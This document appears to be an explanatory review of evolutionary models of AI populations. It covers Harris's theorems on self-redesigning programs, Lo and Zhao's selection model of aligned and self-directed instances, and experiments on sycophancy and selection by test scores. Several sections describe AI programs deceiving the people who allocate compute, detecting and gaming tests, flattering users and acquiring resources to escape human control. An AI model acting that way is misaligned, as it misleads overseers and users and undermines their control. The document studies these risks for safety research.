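| Licence | 15% of 320,065 cases | From restrictive and commercial to permissive |
| Task | 23% | From basic processing of text or speech, through generation and translation, to classification |
| Languages | Often, with fewer in the child | From many languages to English |

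Laufer and colleagues found that the best-fitting ordering of the 20 most common licences accounted for 84 per cent of the changes, compared with about half if the changes were random. A fidelity of 85 per cent is also fairly low. Given the threshold for faulty copying derived earlier, a licence with that fidelity would die out unless its models had about 18 per cent more derivatives than the rest, or other models switched to it.

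So successors do not retain these traits "without developmental bias", and the traits do not meet the stricter conditions in Hendrycks's appendix. However, the traits are labels, and the metadata does not measure whether a model seeks resources or resists shutdown. The labels may also exaggerate how alike sibling models are. About 30 per cent of derivative models have documentation that includes a phrase such as "automatically generated", so some of the resemblance could come from developers using the same software.

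*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analyses Hugging Face by downloads and finds instead that licences allowing open use are losing share, mainly to licences with rules on acceptable use. The two analyses group licences differently and cover different samples, so they may not conflict. They could both be right even for a single set of models, if developers loosen the licence whenever they adapt a model but most downloads go to new models with stricter terms. Most downloads are of models with very short lineages, as only 7 per cent are of models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

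### What counts as the individual?

Counting models and counting downloads amount to different decisions about what the population consists of. There are at least four candidates for the individual.

| Individual | How it multiplies | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | People copy or fine-tune it | A model trained from scratch is not a descendant |
| A running copy | An operator starts another | Copies of the same weights hardly differ |
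| A product line | The developer releases a new version | Each release may change its character |
| A company | It grows, and rarely has offspring | Staff and strategy change |

Some systems do not fit any row neatly. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who observes that a single AI system may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then stop. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to assess the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve, and to set measurable thresholds.

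The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in a 2025 paper that humans and AI could together become a new kind of evolutionary individual, as cells once did when they formed animals. Hochberg told heise online, in *Research: Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?*, that such a change would be "neither unusual nor necessarily threatening", although parts of a larger individual often lose autonomy. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains that these composites would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation for selection to act on them. A person and the chatbot they use every day do not yet meet these conditions.

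The sign of a covariance can depend on what counts as an individual. Suppose two companies, P and Q, each run two AI models, and each model starts with 100 servers.

| Model | Share reinvested | Growth factor | Servers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10% | 1.5 | 150 |
| P2 | 50% | 1.1 | 110 |
| Q1 | 20% | 1.6 | 160 |
| Q2 | 60% | 1.2 | 120 |

Within each company, the model that reinvests less grows faster, perhaps because it spends more on serving its users. But company Q reinvests more on average than company P (40 per cent against 30) and also grows faster (1.4 against 1.3), perhaps because it has cheaper electricity. The covariance between reinvestment and growth is negative across the four models (−0.0375) but positive across the two companies (+0.0025).

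Average reinvestment, weighted by servers, falls from 35 to 32.2 per cent. The Price equation gives this total either way, but divides it differently.

| Individual | Selection term | Transmission term | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | −0.028 | 0 | −0.028 |
| Company | +0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |

A researcher would find selection for expansion when studying the companies, but selection against it when studying the models. Both calculations are correct, because selection among the models within a company appears as a change in the company's character when companies are the unit of study.

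The choice of individual in the Price equation depends on the trait being studied, because the equation itself does not determine it. The individual should be whatever keeps the trait from one period to the next and grows faster or slower because of it. If the trait is a tendency to resist being switched off, the individual is usually a set of weights and its fine-tuned descendants. If the trait is the share of income spent on new data centres, the individual is usually a company, because companies hold the money and decide how to spend it. This would change if AI agents controlled large budgets and their own dispositions determined how much they spent on growth. Until then, strong selection for expansionist companies would not imply selection for expansionist AI, since a company may grow fastest by selling systems that have no tendency to expand.

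## What has been proved about AIs that design their successors?

If programs are the individuals, a forecast needs a rule for how one program produces the next. Biologists usually assume that mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. Harris argues that this assumption will fail for AI systems that design their own successors, because one round of redesign could produce a program with little in common with its predecessor. His paper is the most direct attempt to apply Fisher's theorem to AI. He begins with a case from biology in which the type with the highest fitness loses.

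### Survival of the flattest

In a fitness landscape, height represents fitness and neighbouring points represent similar genotypes. A landscape might have one tall, narrow peak and one low, broad peak. When mutations are rare, organisms on the tall peak win. But organisms on the broad peak can win when mutations are common, because their offspring do nearly as well as their parents, while most offspring from the tall peak land far down its slopes.

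Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, explain this with a replacement rate, a type's fitness multiplied by the fraction of its offspring that do not mutate. Suppose one type has three offspring and another has two, but the first mutates twice as often. At mutation rates of 20 and 10 per cent, the replacement rates are 2.4 and 1.8, so the first type wins. At 60 and 30 per cent, they are 1.2 and 1.4, so the second wins.

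Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth factor of a population around a bell-shaped peak:

growth factor = *f*ₘₐₓ × (2/(2 + *ν* + √(*ν*² + 4*ν*)))^(*d*/2)

Here *f*ₘₐₓ is the height of the peak, *d* is the number of dimensions in which genotypes vary, and *ν* is the squared ratio of the typical mutation size to the peak's width. In two dimensions, a peak of height 3 that is as wide as a typical mutation gives a growth factor of 1.15, while a peak half as high but ten times as wide gives 1.36.

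In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (2007), Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues observed the effect in two populations of an animal virus. The faster-replicating population won under ordinary conditions, but the more robust one won when the researchers added enough of a mutation-causing chemical. On average, harmful mutations had about seven times as large an effect in the fast population. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) confirmed the prediction in self-replicating computer programs. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, lethal mutations became rarer as the networks evolved, which also suggests selection for robustness.

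*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* objects to contrasting the flattest with the fittest, because robustness to mutation is a component of fitness. This is partly a matter of definition, since Harris uses "fitness" only for a program's immediate growth factor and so needs another name for how its descendants do in the long run.

### A tree with no way back

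Mutations to DNA have no strong bias in any direction, and in the standard model the population settles into a fixed mix of types. Harris expects neither to hold for AI. The number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. He assumes that redesign never returns to an earlier point, so his programs form an infinite tree growing from one starting program. Even a copy of an old program counts as a new point on the tree.

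Write *y* for the amount of each program in the population. Then

*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σ *Q*ₙₘ*f*ₘ*y*ₘ(*t*)

where *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m* designs program *n*, *f*ₘ is the fitness of *m*, and the sum covers all programs *m*. Growth comes first and redesign second, as in the earlier example of expansionists with faulty copying.

People control *f*, because they decide how much compute to give each program's successors, perhaps based on scores on set tasks or their own judgement. They do not control *Q*, because what a program designs follows mechanically from its code. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) similarly separates generating changes from selecting them, and does not assume that the accepted changes are improvements.

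Each program has its own design probabilities, so successors can be better or worse designers than their predecessors. This is realistic, since in *Hyperagents* (2026), agents that could rewrite their own self-modification procedure began to measure their performance and accumulate knowledge for later generations.

Fisher's theorem covers only the selection term of the Price equation. When AIs make large design changes from one generation to the next, the transmission term can easily outweigh the selection term, and Harris notes that fitness may even converge to zero.

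A single line of descent shows that fitness can fall towards zero even when every assumption of the model holds. Suppose each program designs one successor that is half as fit as itself, so that fitness goes from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on. Selection cannot prevent the decline because only one program exists at a time, and it receives all the compute however unfit it is.

### The lineage exponent

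To predict which programs will have descendants in the distant future, Harris defines a lineage exponent. Take a program and average the fitness of its descendants in each generation, giving each descendant a weight equal to its share of the lineage. The lineage grows by that average factor in each generation. The lineage exponent is the long-run geometric mean of these factors:

*g* = lim (*f̄*₀ × *f̄*₁ × … × *f̄*ₛ₋₁)^(1/*s*)

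as the number of generations *s* increases. Its logarithm is the long-run growth rate that decided between the bold and steady lineages earlier.

As with the bold lineage, fluctuations that affect a whole generation lower the exponent, while differences between programs in the same generation average out.

A successor's lineage exponent cannot exceed its predecessor's, because the predecessor's lineage includes all of the successor's descendants and so must grow at least as fast in the long run. Fitness itself can still rise, as in one of Harris's examples, where each program is equally likely to design a fitter or a less fit successor and the size of the change halves with every generation.

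| Program | Fitness | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 1 | 2 |
| Up | 1.5 | 2 |
| Down | 0.5 | 1 |
| Up, then up | 1.75 | 2 |
| Up, then down | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Down, then up | 0.75 | 1 |

The fifth program is fitter than the starting program, but its exponent has fallen from 2 to 1.5 because none of its descendants can exceed a fitness of 1.5. Its lineage will shrink to a negligible share. Only the lineages of programs that have gone up at every step survive.

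Harris's takeover criterion, the conditional result mentioned at the start, applies the same idea to traits. The programs with a trait take over if, as a group, they have a higher long-run growth factor than the rest. A group's growth includes programs that acquire the trait through redesign. Some groups have no settled long-run growth factor, because good and bad stretches alternate and each is far longer than the last. In that case, the lower limit of the winning group's growth factor must exceed the upper limit of the losing group's.

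If the factors are equal, the criterion does not determine the outcome. For example, a line whose fitness in generation *t* is *t*/(*t* + 1) has the same exponent as a line whose fitness is always 1, but the first line dies out.

The takeover criterion follows almost directly from its premise, since a group that grows faster in the long run will end up as nearly the whole population. It is hard to find out which group that is, because a group's growth exponent depends on descendants that nobody has run yet. Current performance can be a poor guide. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, studied coding agents that rewrite their own code, and measured an agent's potential by the performance of its best eventual descendant. An agent's own benchmark results correlated only weakly with that potential. When they chose which agents to modify based on how well all of each agent's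 descendants had done so far, they found better agents with less computing time. They measured test scores rather than growth, but their results support Harris's distinction between a program's fitness and its lineage's prospects.

### Two ways to prevent collapse

Harris studies two conditions that rule out the line of ever less fit programs. Both involve a fixed probability *η*, which can be small. The symbol *f*\* denotes the upper limit of the fitness that any chain of redesigns from the starting program can reach.

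Under the weaker condition, *η*-preservation, every program has a probability of at least *η* of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. The population's long-run growth factor is then at least *ηf*\*. This bound comes from starting with a program whose fitness is close to *f*\* and counting only the descendants whose fitness never fell along the way. In each generation this group grows by a factor of nearly *f*\* or more, and at least a fraction *η* of it remains. The result closely resembles Bull and colleagues' replacement rate.

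The stronger condition, *η*-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least *η* of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. Under this condition, mean fitness converges to *f*\* if fitness is bounded.

The difference is large even in the line of declining programs. Suppose one successor in ten is a copy and the other nine are half as fit as their predecessor. An ordinary copy designs successors as badly as the original did, while a locked copy only copies itself. The table gives mean fitness.

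| Generation | No copies | Ordinary copies | Locked copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Long run | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

With ordinary copies, mean fitness settles exactly at the floor of *ηf*\*, and only about one program in a thousand is as good as the first. With locking, copies of the first program make up 93 per cent of the population by the fifth generation. But mean fitness only returns to where it started, because locking preserves the best design found so far but doesn't help programs find a better one.

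Preservation does not even guarantee that mean fitness converges. Harris constructs a population with a main line of descent that produces worthless side branches in one generation and moderately fit ones in the next. If the main line has fitness 1, and *η* and the fitness of the better branches are both 0.5, mean fitness ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.625 forever.

### Why locked copies win

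The proof of convergence compares two groups of programs. Suppose that *f*\* is 2 and *η* is 10 per cent, with a threshold slightly below *f*\*, such as 1.9. One group contains the locked programs with a fitness above 1.9, and the other contains all other programs.

The locked group's long-run growth factor is above 1.9 because some chain of redesigns leads to a program with fitness above 1.9, and its locked copies keep that fitness forever.

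The other group grows by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation. A member with a fitness of 1.9 or less adds at most 1.9 successors to the group. Any fitter member must be unlocked, so at least 10 per cent of its successors are locked copies that belong to the first group. Its fitness is at most 2, so it adds at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 successors to its own group.

The takeover criterion therefore implies that the locked group's share approaches 100 per cent. The same reasoning works for any threshold between 1.9 and 2, so mean fitness must converge to 2.

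A less welcome consequence is that nearly all programs end up locked, so redesign almost stops. The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly this happens. If a locked program starts as a millionth of the population and grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation while everything else grows by a factor of 1.1, it needs about 159 generations to reach half the population.

### If fitness has no upper limit

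The second step of the proof fails when fitness is unbounded, because an unlocked program can be so fit that its unlocked successors outgrow every earlier locked program. Harris gives an example in which each program on the main line is enormously fitter than the one before. Of each main-line program's successors, 10 per cent are locked copies, 1 per cent continue the main line and 89 per cent have zero fitness. Nearly 89 per cent of the population therefore has zero fitness in every generation, even though mean fitness grows without limit. Harris proves that with locking and unbounded fitness, mean fitness must repeatedly reach new highs, but he does not know whether it can also keep falling back to low levels.

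A fixed supply of chips would not bound fitness in the sense the theorem requires. Shares depend only on relative fitness, so each new program could still receive a thousand times as much compute per copy as the last while total compute stayed the same. A scoring rule with a maximum, such as the percentage of tasks solved, would bound fitness if people allocated compute in proportion to the score.

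### Usefulness and deception

High fitness benefits people only if fitter programs are also useful. Harris lets a program's usefulness vary randomly around an average that depends on its fitness, and adds up the contributions of all running programs. If that average changes continuously with fitness, and fitness is locked and bounded as before, expected usefulness converges to the average for programs with a fitness of *f*\*. This limit may be lower than the expected usefulness at the start. For example, if average usefulness peaks at a fitness of 1.5 and *f*\* is higher, selection will carry the population past the peak.

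The result also doesn't cover catastrophes that a single program could cause. Among a billion running programs, a share of one in a million is still a thousand programs. In Harris's example, usefulness is the logarithm of fitness, so a program with zero fitness has a usefulness of minus infinity. Expected usefulness can then be minus infinity even as the share of such programs approaches zero.

Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two contributions, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who allocate compute. He assumes that any level of capability can occur with any level of deception, and that neither trait in a program affects the other trait in its successors. With locking and bounded fitness, both contributions converge to their maximum. If capability can add at most 1.0 to fitness and deception at most 0.2, a program reaches the highest total, 1.2, only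 by being as capable and as deceptive as possible. The conclusion would be the same if deception could add only 0.01, though convergence would probably take much longer.

The assumption that capability and deception are independent matters a great deal. Suppose that a fully deceptive program could have a capability contribution of at most 0.7, because deception uses up resources. Its total would be 0.9, and an honest program with a total of 1.0 would beat it. Deception would also lose if evaluators usually caught it and withdrew compute. But if the skills that make a program capable also make it better at deceiving, capability and deception could rise together faster than Harris's model implies.

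Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators. He accepts that programs might still exploit flaws in the tests. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) warns that repeated optimisation against a fixed set of tests may encourage adaptation to those particular tests. This problem weakens Harris's suggestion more than he allows, because people also read test scores, and a program that does well only when it detects a test misleads them even when no person did the scoring.

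### How realistic is locking?

Copying a program exactly is easy. *AGI and Lock-In* argues that digital error correction would make errors extremely unlikely even over millions or billions of years. But a locked copy must also keep the same fitness, which depends on more than the program's code. An exact copy of today's best coding model will receive less compute once people want different work done. Harris's theorem therefore applies only if people keep rewarding the same things indefinitely.

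Someone also has to make the locked copies. Harris treats the probabilities of different designs as outside human control, yet locking is a condition on those probabilities. An operator could meet this condition by saving a copy of each program and reserving some compute for it, so locking is better understood as a policy than as a prediction about what AI systems will design.

Researchers already do something similar. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one coding agent that could rewrite its own code, although the language model inside it stayed fixed. They archived every version that could still edit code, and any archived version could be the starting point for a new one. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their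 own predecessors. When the researchers kept only the latest working version, a setup that resembles Harris's single line of descent, a bad modification made later improvements harder, and the results were worse.

However, an archived agent isn't quite a locked copy, because it stays in storage and does not multiply. The archive preserves good starting points, while Harris's proof requires locked programs to take a growing share of the compute. Zhang and colleagues also wrote the archive's rules and did not let the agents change them. An AI system that controlled its own archive might not keep the versions people would want it to.

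Chance is also a problem when there are few programs. Harris treats the population as a continuous quantity, so a tenth of each program's successors are always locked copies. If the first program in the declining line designs only one successor, there is a 90 per cent chance that the successor is not locked, in which case the original level of fitness is lost for good. Bull and colleagues describe the same danger in finite biological populations, which eventually lose their best type by chance if mutation cannot recreate it.

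### Rivals, mergers and resources

Harris acknowledges that his programs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to rivals, and that they cannot adjust their designs to the state of the population. A program's fitness does not depend on which other programs are running, which rules out contests like Hawk-Dove. If fitness did depend on rivals, there might be no fixed maximum for the population to approach.

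The tree also excludes recombination, since every program has exactly one predecessor. Real self-improving systems already share information and components between branches. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) gave all branches of a tree of agents a shared program for predicting which changes would work, and improved it with results from every branch. They also describe earlier systems that combine modules from existing agents. A good component from a failing lineage can then survive inside a successful one, so the lineage exponent no longer determines which components last.

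Resource-seeking does not appear in any of Harris's theorems. In his interpretation, people allocate the compute, so a tendency to acquire more of it spreads only if they reward that tendency, knowingly or not. If they reward only test scores, a program that puts effort into acquiring servers may lose to one that puts that effort into the tests.

But the algebra is the same whatever determines fitness. If programs could earn, buy or steal the compute that runs their successors, fitness would include the compute they obtained. If expansion then replaced deception in Harris's two-part model, the proof would show expansion rising to its maximum. The proof would still require locking, bounded fitness and the assumption that expansion adds to fitness without reducing capability.

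## Can selection favour AI that serves humans?

An AI lineage that people copy because it helps them might outgrow one that gathers resources for itself. The economist Tyler Cowen made this argument against Hendrycks in his 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Cowen could not see why Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent without a formal model, and asked for one.

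Selection may favour AI that serves humans for two reasons. First, people will, at least for a while, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Cowen remarked that he did not look for ruthlessness when hiring assistants, though some buyers may want ruthless systems. Second, people can offer AIs contracts in which pay depends on results. In economic theory, such contracts can get ideal work from an agent that is indifferent to risk. An agent that dislikes risk will shirk somewhat, and if it stops working altogether, people can stop investing in it.

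Lo and Zhao published a model in November 2026 that comes close to what Cowen asked for. In it, selection can favour AI that serves people even when serving them slows the AI's growth, but only if people direct their help accurately and AI systems continue to need it.

### Insurance against shared failures

In Lo and Zhao's model, each individual is an instance, defined as a fixed amount of compute. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. A self-directed instance spends everything it earns on creating more instances. An aligned instance gives up a fraction *c* of its earnings to provide a service to people, such as public-health work. "Aligned" here refers only to behaviour, not to the system's goals. The heritable trait of a lineage is its aligned share, the probability that each of its instances takes the aligned action.

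In some generations a shock hits every instance of a lineage at once, perhaps because of a flaw in their shared weights or a power failure. Instances then survive only if people restore them, which happens with probability *s* (the targeting accuracy) for an aligned instance and 1 − *s* for a self-directed one. People may also reward instances in ordinary generations, with the same accuracy.

Samuel Butler predicted that machines would become supreme but would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao show why dependence is not enough. If one lineage makes people healthier or richer, and people then restore all lineages equally, its rivals gain just as much without giving up anything to help. Selection therefore favours no alignment when *s* is 1/2.

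With accurate targeting, a lineage can do best by mixing the two actions. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a simple example in which an environment rewards completing a task in 80 per cent of generations and obeying a rule in the other 20 per cent, and only instances that did the rewarded thing leave copies. An instance that always does the task has the best chance of success, 80 per cent, but a lineage of such instances dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The fastest-growing lineage has 80 per cent of its instances do the task and 20 per cent obey the rule, although each instance then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time.

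In Lo and Zhao's model, the rare event is a shock. Suppose shocks occur in 2 per cent of generations, serving people takes a tenth of an instance's earnings, and after a shock people restore every aligned instance and no others. In an ordinary generation, a self-directed instance has 1.5 successors and an aligned one has 1.35. A restored instance has one successor. A lineage then grows by the following factors.

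| Aligned share | Ordinary generation | Shock | Compound growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.500 | 0 | Extinct at the first shock |
| 5% | 1.493 | 0.05 | 1.394 |
| 20% | 1.470 | 0.20 | 1.413 |
| 50% | 1.425 | 0.50 | 1.395 |
| 100% | 1.350 | 1.00 | 1.342 |

The last column comes from the long-run growth rate. A lineage with no aligned instances grows fastest until the first shock, but has only a 13 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations. The best share of aligned instances here is 20 per cent, which is the shock probability (0.02) divided by the fitness an aligned instance loses by serving humans (0.1).

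### Hedge, leakage and substitution

Lo and Zhao's Theorem 1 extends this result to inaccurate targeting, self-repair and rewards. Let *r* here stand for 2*s* − 1, the difference between an aligned and a self-directed instance's chances of getting help. Let *B* be the reward as a fraction of ordinary earnings, and *a* the lineage's capacity to restore its own instances, relative to human capacity. If people do better than chance and *rB* is less than *c*, selection favours the aligned share

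*p*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*)/(*c* − *rB*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)*a*/*r*

where *p* is the shock probability. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero, and if it gives more than 1, every instance is aligned.

The first term, which Lo and Zhao call the hedge, is the value of alignment as insurance. It rises when shocks are frequent or service takes few resources. The second term, leakage, reflects the insurance that self-directed instances get without serving people, when people restore them by mistake. The third, substitution, reflects the insurance that a lineage provides for itself.

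Without rewards, and with the same shock probability and cost as before, the terms are as follows.

| Conditions | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect targeting, no self-repair | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 90% accuracy, no self-repair | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | 8% |
| 90% accuracy, self-repair at 5% of human capacity | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 | Under 2% |

An error rate of one in ten removes more than half of the alignment. If accuracy falls below about 85.5 per cent, no alignment survives, even when AI cannot repair itself. With perfect targeting, self-repair at about 20 per cent of human capacity also eliminates alignment.

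Rewards can do much more than restoration to promote alignment. When *rB* is at least as large as *c*, the expected reward covers the cost of service, and selection favours full alignment regardless of how well a lineage can repair itself. This condition resembles Hamilton's rule, under which costly help evolves if the benefit multiplied by the relatedness of helper and recipient exceeds the cost. Here, targeting accuracy replaces relatedness. In the example, at 90 per cent accuracy, a reward of 12.5 per cent of ordinary earnings is enough for full alignment, and a 5 per cent reward raises the aligned share from 8 to 21 per cent.

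Cowen's argument fits this condition better than it fits the hedge, because customers who pay for useful AI reward it continually, not only after a disaster. Most of Lo and Zhao's more pessimistic results assume that there are no such rewards. But payment may not keep up with what AI can earn elsewhere. If service takes up a tenth of an instance's compute, and that compute becomes more valuable for other purposes, a fixed payment will eventually be less than the compute could earn from them.

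The hedge also depends on the instances of a lineage acting independently, so that some are aligned when a shock arrives. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao examine what happens if all of them take the same action in each generation. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the example, full alignment requires an accuracy of at least 99.4 per cent, even without self-repair. With perfect targeting, self-repair at 0.6 per cent of human capacity is enough to eliminate full alignment. Copies of one model may well act alike, so the 20 per cent figure looks fragile.

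### How the incentive erodes

A lineage can spend its earnings on its own backups instead of on serving people. At 90 per cent accuracy and a cost of a tenth, each 1 per cent of earnings spent on service buys extra restoration worth 8 per cent of human capacity. If spending the same amount on backups buys more restoration than that, selection shifts entirely to self-repair and the aligned share drops to zero.

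Alignment can also disappear without any new technology, because a growing AI population has to share whatever restoration people can provide. Each instance can still repair itself as well as before but gets less help from people. In the last row of the table above, selection favours no alignment once the AI population has grown by only about 27 per cent. If AI can keep growing without human help, the loss of alignment is permanent. Otherwise, later shocks shrink the population and alignment may return.

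The remaining threat to alignment is people's own behaviour. Working out which systems deserve help takes effort, while everyone may benefit from the alignment it produces. Lo and Zhao therefore let selection act on people too, some of whom target their help while others give it at random. If both groups benefit equally, those who help at random displace those who target, because they avoid the effort. In the example without self-repair, alignment vanishes once fewer than about 71 per cent of people target their help, even if those who target never make a mistake. Targeting can last only if the people who do it keep enough of the benefit for themselves and are numerous enough to begin with.

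The model is least convincing where it treats careful checking as a heritable human trait, since people can change their habits or pay a regulator within a few years. But free-riding does not depend on heredity. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a replicator model where users and developers copy whatever works for others like them.

In one simulation by Bashir and colleagues, a developer earned 4 per round from each user, paid 0.5 to make its AI safe, and faced a penalty of only 0.1 if it did not. Unsafe AI earned 3.9 per round from users who never checked, while safe AI earned 3.5. Users who checked dropped an unsafe product after the first of ten rounds, which cut its average earnings to 0.39 per round. When checking cost little, developers quickly became safe. At a checking cost of 0.5, behaviour cycled as users checked less once products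 were safe, developers went back to unsafe AI, and users resumed checking. At a cost of 1, users eventually gave up on AI and developers remained unsafe. Bashir and colleagues also show that a penalty larger than the cost of safety makes safe AI stable even if users never check.

### How much alignment do people need?

The aligned share that maximises a lineage's growth may be too small for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity speeds up human population growth, that self-directed activity slows it down, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the effects can strengthen without limit, the share that people need is

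harm/(benefit + harm)

where the harm is that of one unit of self-directed activity and the benefit is that of one unit of aligned activity. If the two are equal, at least half of all activity has to be aligned. An aligned share of 20 per cent is enough only if a unit of service does more than four times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm. At the 8 per cent share that selection favours under 90 per cent accuracy, it would have to do about twelve times as much.

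In this model, the human population declines to zero if the aligned share is too small and AI can outgrow people without their help. AI that cannot repair itself does not eliminate people. As the human population falls, people can restore fewer AI instances, so shocks cut the AI population more deeply and its harmful influence fades.

Luck can matter when AI can repair itself and human repair capacity grows with the human population. The aligned share reached the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 simulated histories with the same starting point and settings. Early shocks helped people by slowing the AI population's growth while human repair capacity was still increasing.

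Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from illustrative ranges, assuming no rewards and no self-repair. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9 per cent of them, but as much as people needed in only 2.4 per cent. The second figure rose to 36.4 per cent with a reward of 20 per cent of earnings, and to 99.7 per cent without rewards when shocks were more frequent, serving people took fewer resources, targeting was more accurate and people needed less alignment. The contrast shows how strongly the pessimistic result depends on the chosen ranges. None of these figures is a probability of survival, because nobody knows how often a failure would destroy every copy of a lineage that people did not restore.

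These results describe the long run. In three sets of simulations that began with mostly aligned AI, the typical time to come within five percentage points of the final share ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. Developers could retrain successors long before then, which would change the trait through the transmission term rather than selection. Lo and Zhao find more generally that human control over copying can establish alignment but does not guarantee that it will last.

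### When approval and service come apart

Cowen wrote of AIs that please people, whereas Lo and Zhao's aligned instances benefit them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found a gap between pleasing people and benefiting them. Across 11 language models, AI endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases drawn from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

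Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss one of their own quarrels with either a flattering or a less flattering AI. Those who used the flattering AI became about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. People also trusted flattering systems more and were more inclined to use them again. If people copy the systems they prefer, they may select for flattery even though it is harmful.

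El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when approval directly shapes a model. Two small language models wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign messages or social media posts, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on its own winning messages. The trained models won more often but mostly behaved worse. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose from 1.7 to as much as 4.8 per cent, although the same training method reduced it from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent in the other's. Real people preferred a trained model's sales pitches to the original's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

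Both experiments are relevant to targeting accuracy, although training on winning messages is not competition between lineages. Lo and Zhao assume that people are never worse than chance at directing help to systems that benefit them. If flattery or deception wins approval, accuracy could fall below 1/2, and human choice would then work against alignment in every generation. Brennan and colleagues observe that a badly designed environment can produce bad conduct as effectively as a good one produces good conduct.

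### Selecting models by their test scores

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied the gap between how beneficial models appear and how beneficial they are over many generations. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a test signal, which affects the model's score, and a true value, which is its effect on the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive but its value is negative. Models with higher scores leave more successors, and true value has no direct effect on reproduction.

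Eicher ran five versions of the simulation, of increasing complexity, with 50 runs for each setting. In the simplest, successors were exact copies, and the main variable was the correlation between signals and values. When the two were unrelated, a quarter of beliefs were deceptive at the start. Selection raised this to 35 per cent, because it removed beliefs with negative signals whether they were good or bad. With a perfect correlation, no beliefs were deceptive, and average true value rose from about zero to 0.40. Making reproduction depend more strongly on test scores had little effect on either outcome.

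A later version drew beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. The benign and deceptive clusters had the same average test signal, so the test could not be used to tell them apart. When the deceptive cluster supplied a tenth of the beliefs at the start, 32 per cent of beliefs were deceptive at the end. Eicher finds this increase troubling, but the final figure counts all beliefs with negative value, and the other clusters also contain some. More than a tenth of beliefs must therefore have had negative value from the start.

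With random mutations, the average score under strong selection reached 0.96, compared with 0.70 without them. But true value fell slightly as selection became stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083.

The most complex version compared six changes with a baseline. Updating the tests to target common deceptive beliefs did not significantly raise scores and lowered true value by 0.060. Evaluators whose judgement improved over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered scores by 0.101. Only the combination of both changes with mutation raised true value significantly (by 0.122) and reduced the deceptive share (by 8.7 points) while keeping scores near the baseline.

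Eicher concludes that no single measure is sufficient. That may be right, but the simulation did not test the measures in pairs, so it cannot show that all three are necessary. It also models "improving evaluators" by assuming that the correlation between signal and value rises, so it shows how much good judgement would help but not whether people can acquire it. A lower score is not clearly a loss if the test has become a better guide to true value.

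### Who controls the copying

Three hypothetical lineages, A, B and C, which reinvest 10, 30 and 50 per cent of their resources, illustrate how the direction of selection can reverse. When each lineage grows by reinvesting its own resources, it grows by a factor of one plus the fraction it reinvests, and C takes over.

Now suppose that people control all new compute and allot it according to how much each lineage spends on serving them. Attempts to buy growth achieve nothing, and everything that a lineage does not spend on them goes to its users. Let the growth factor be

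*w* = 1 + 0.5(1 − *z*)

where *z* is again the fraction spent on expansion. A then grows by 1.45, B by 1.35 and C by 1.25. The covariance between expansion and fitness changes from +0.0244 to −0.0122, average spending on expansion falls from 24 to 23.1 per cent in the first period, and A takes over if copying is perfect and the rule stays the same.

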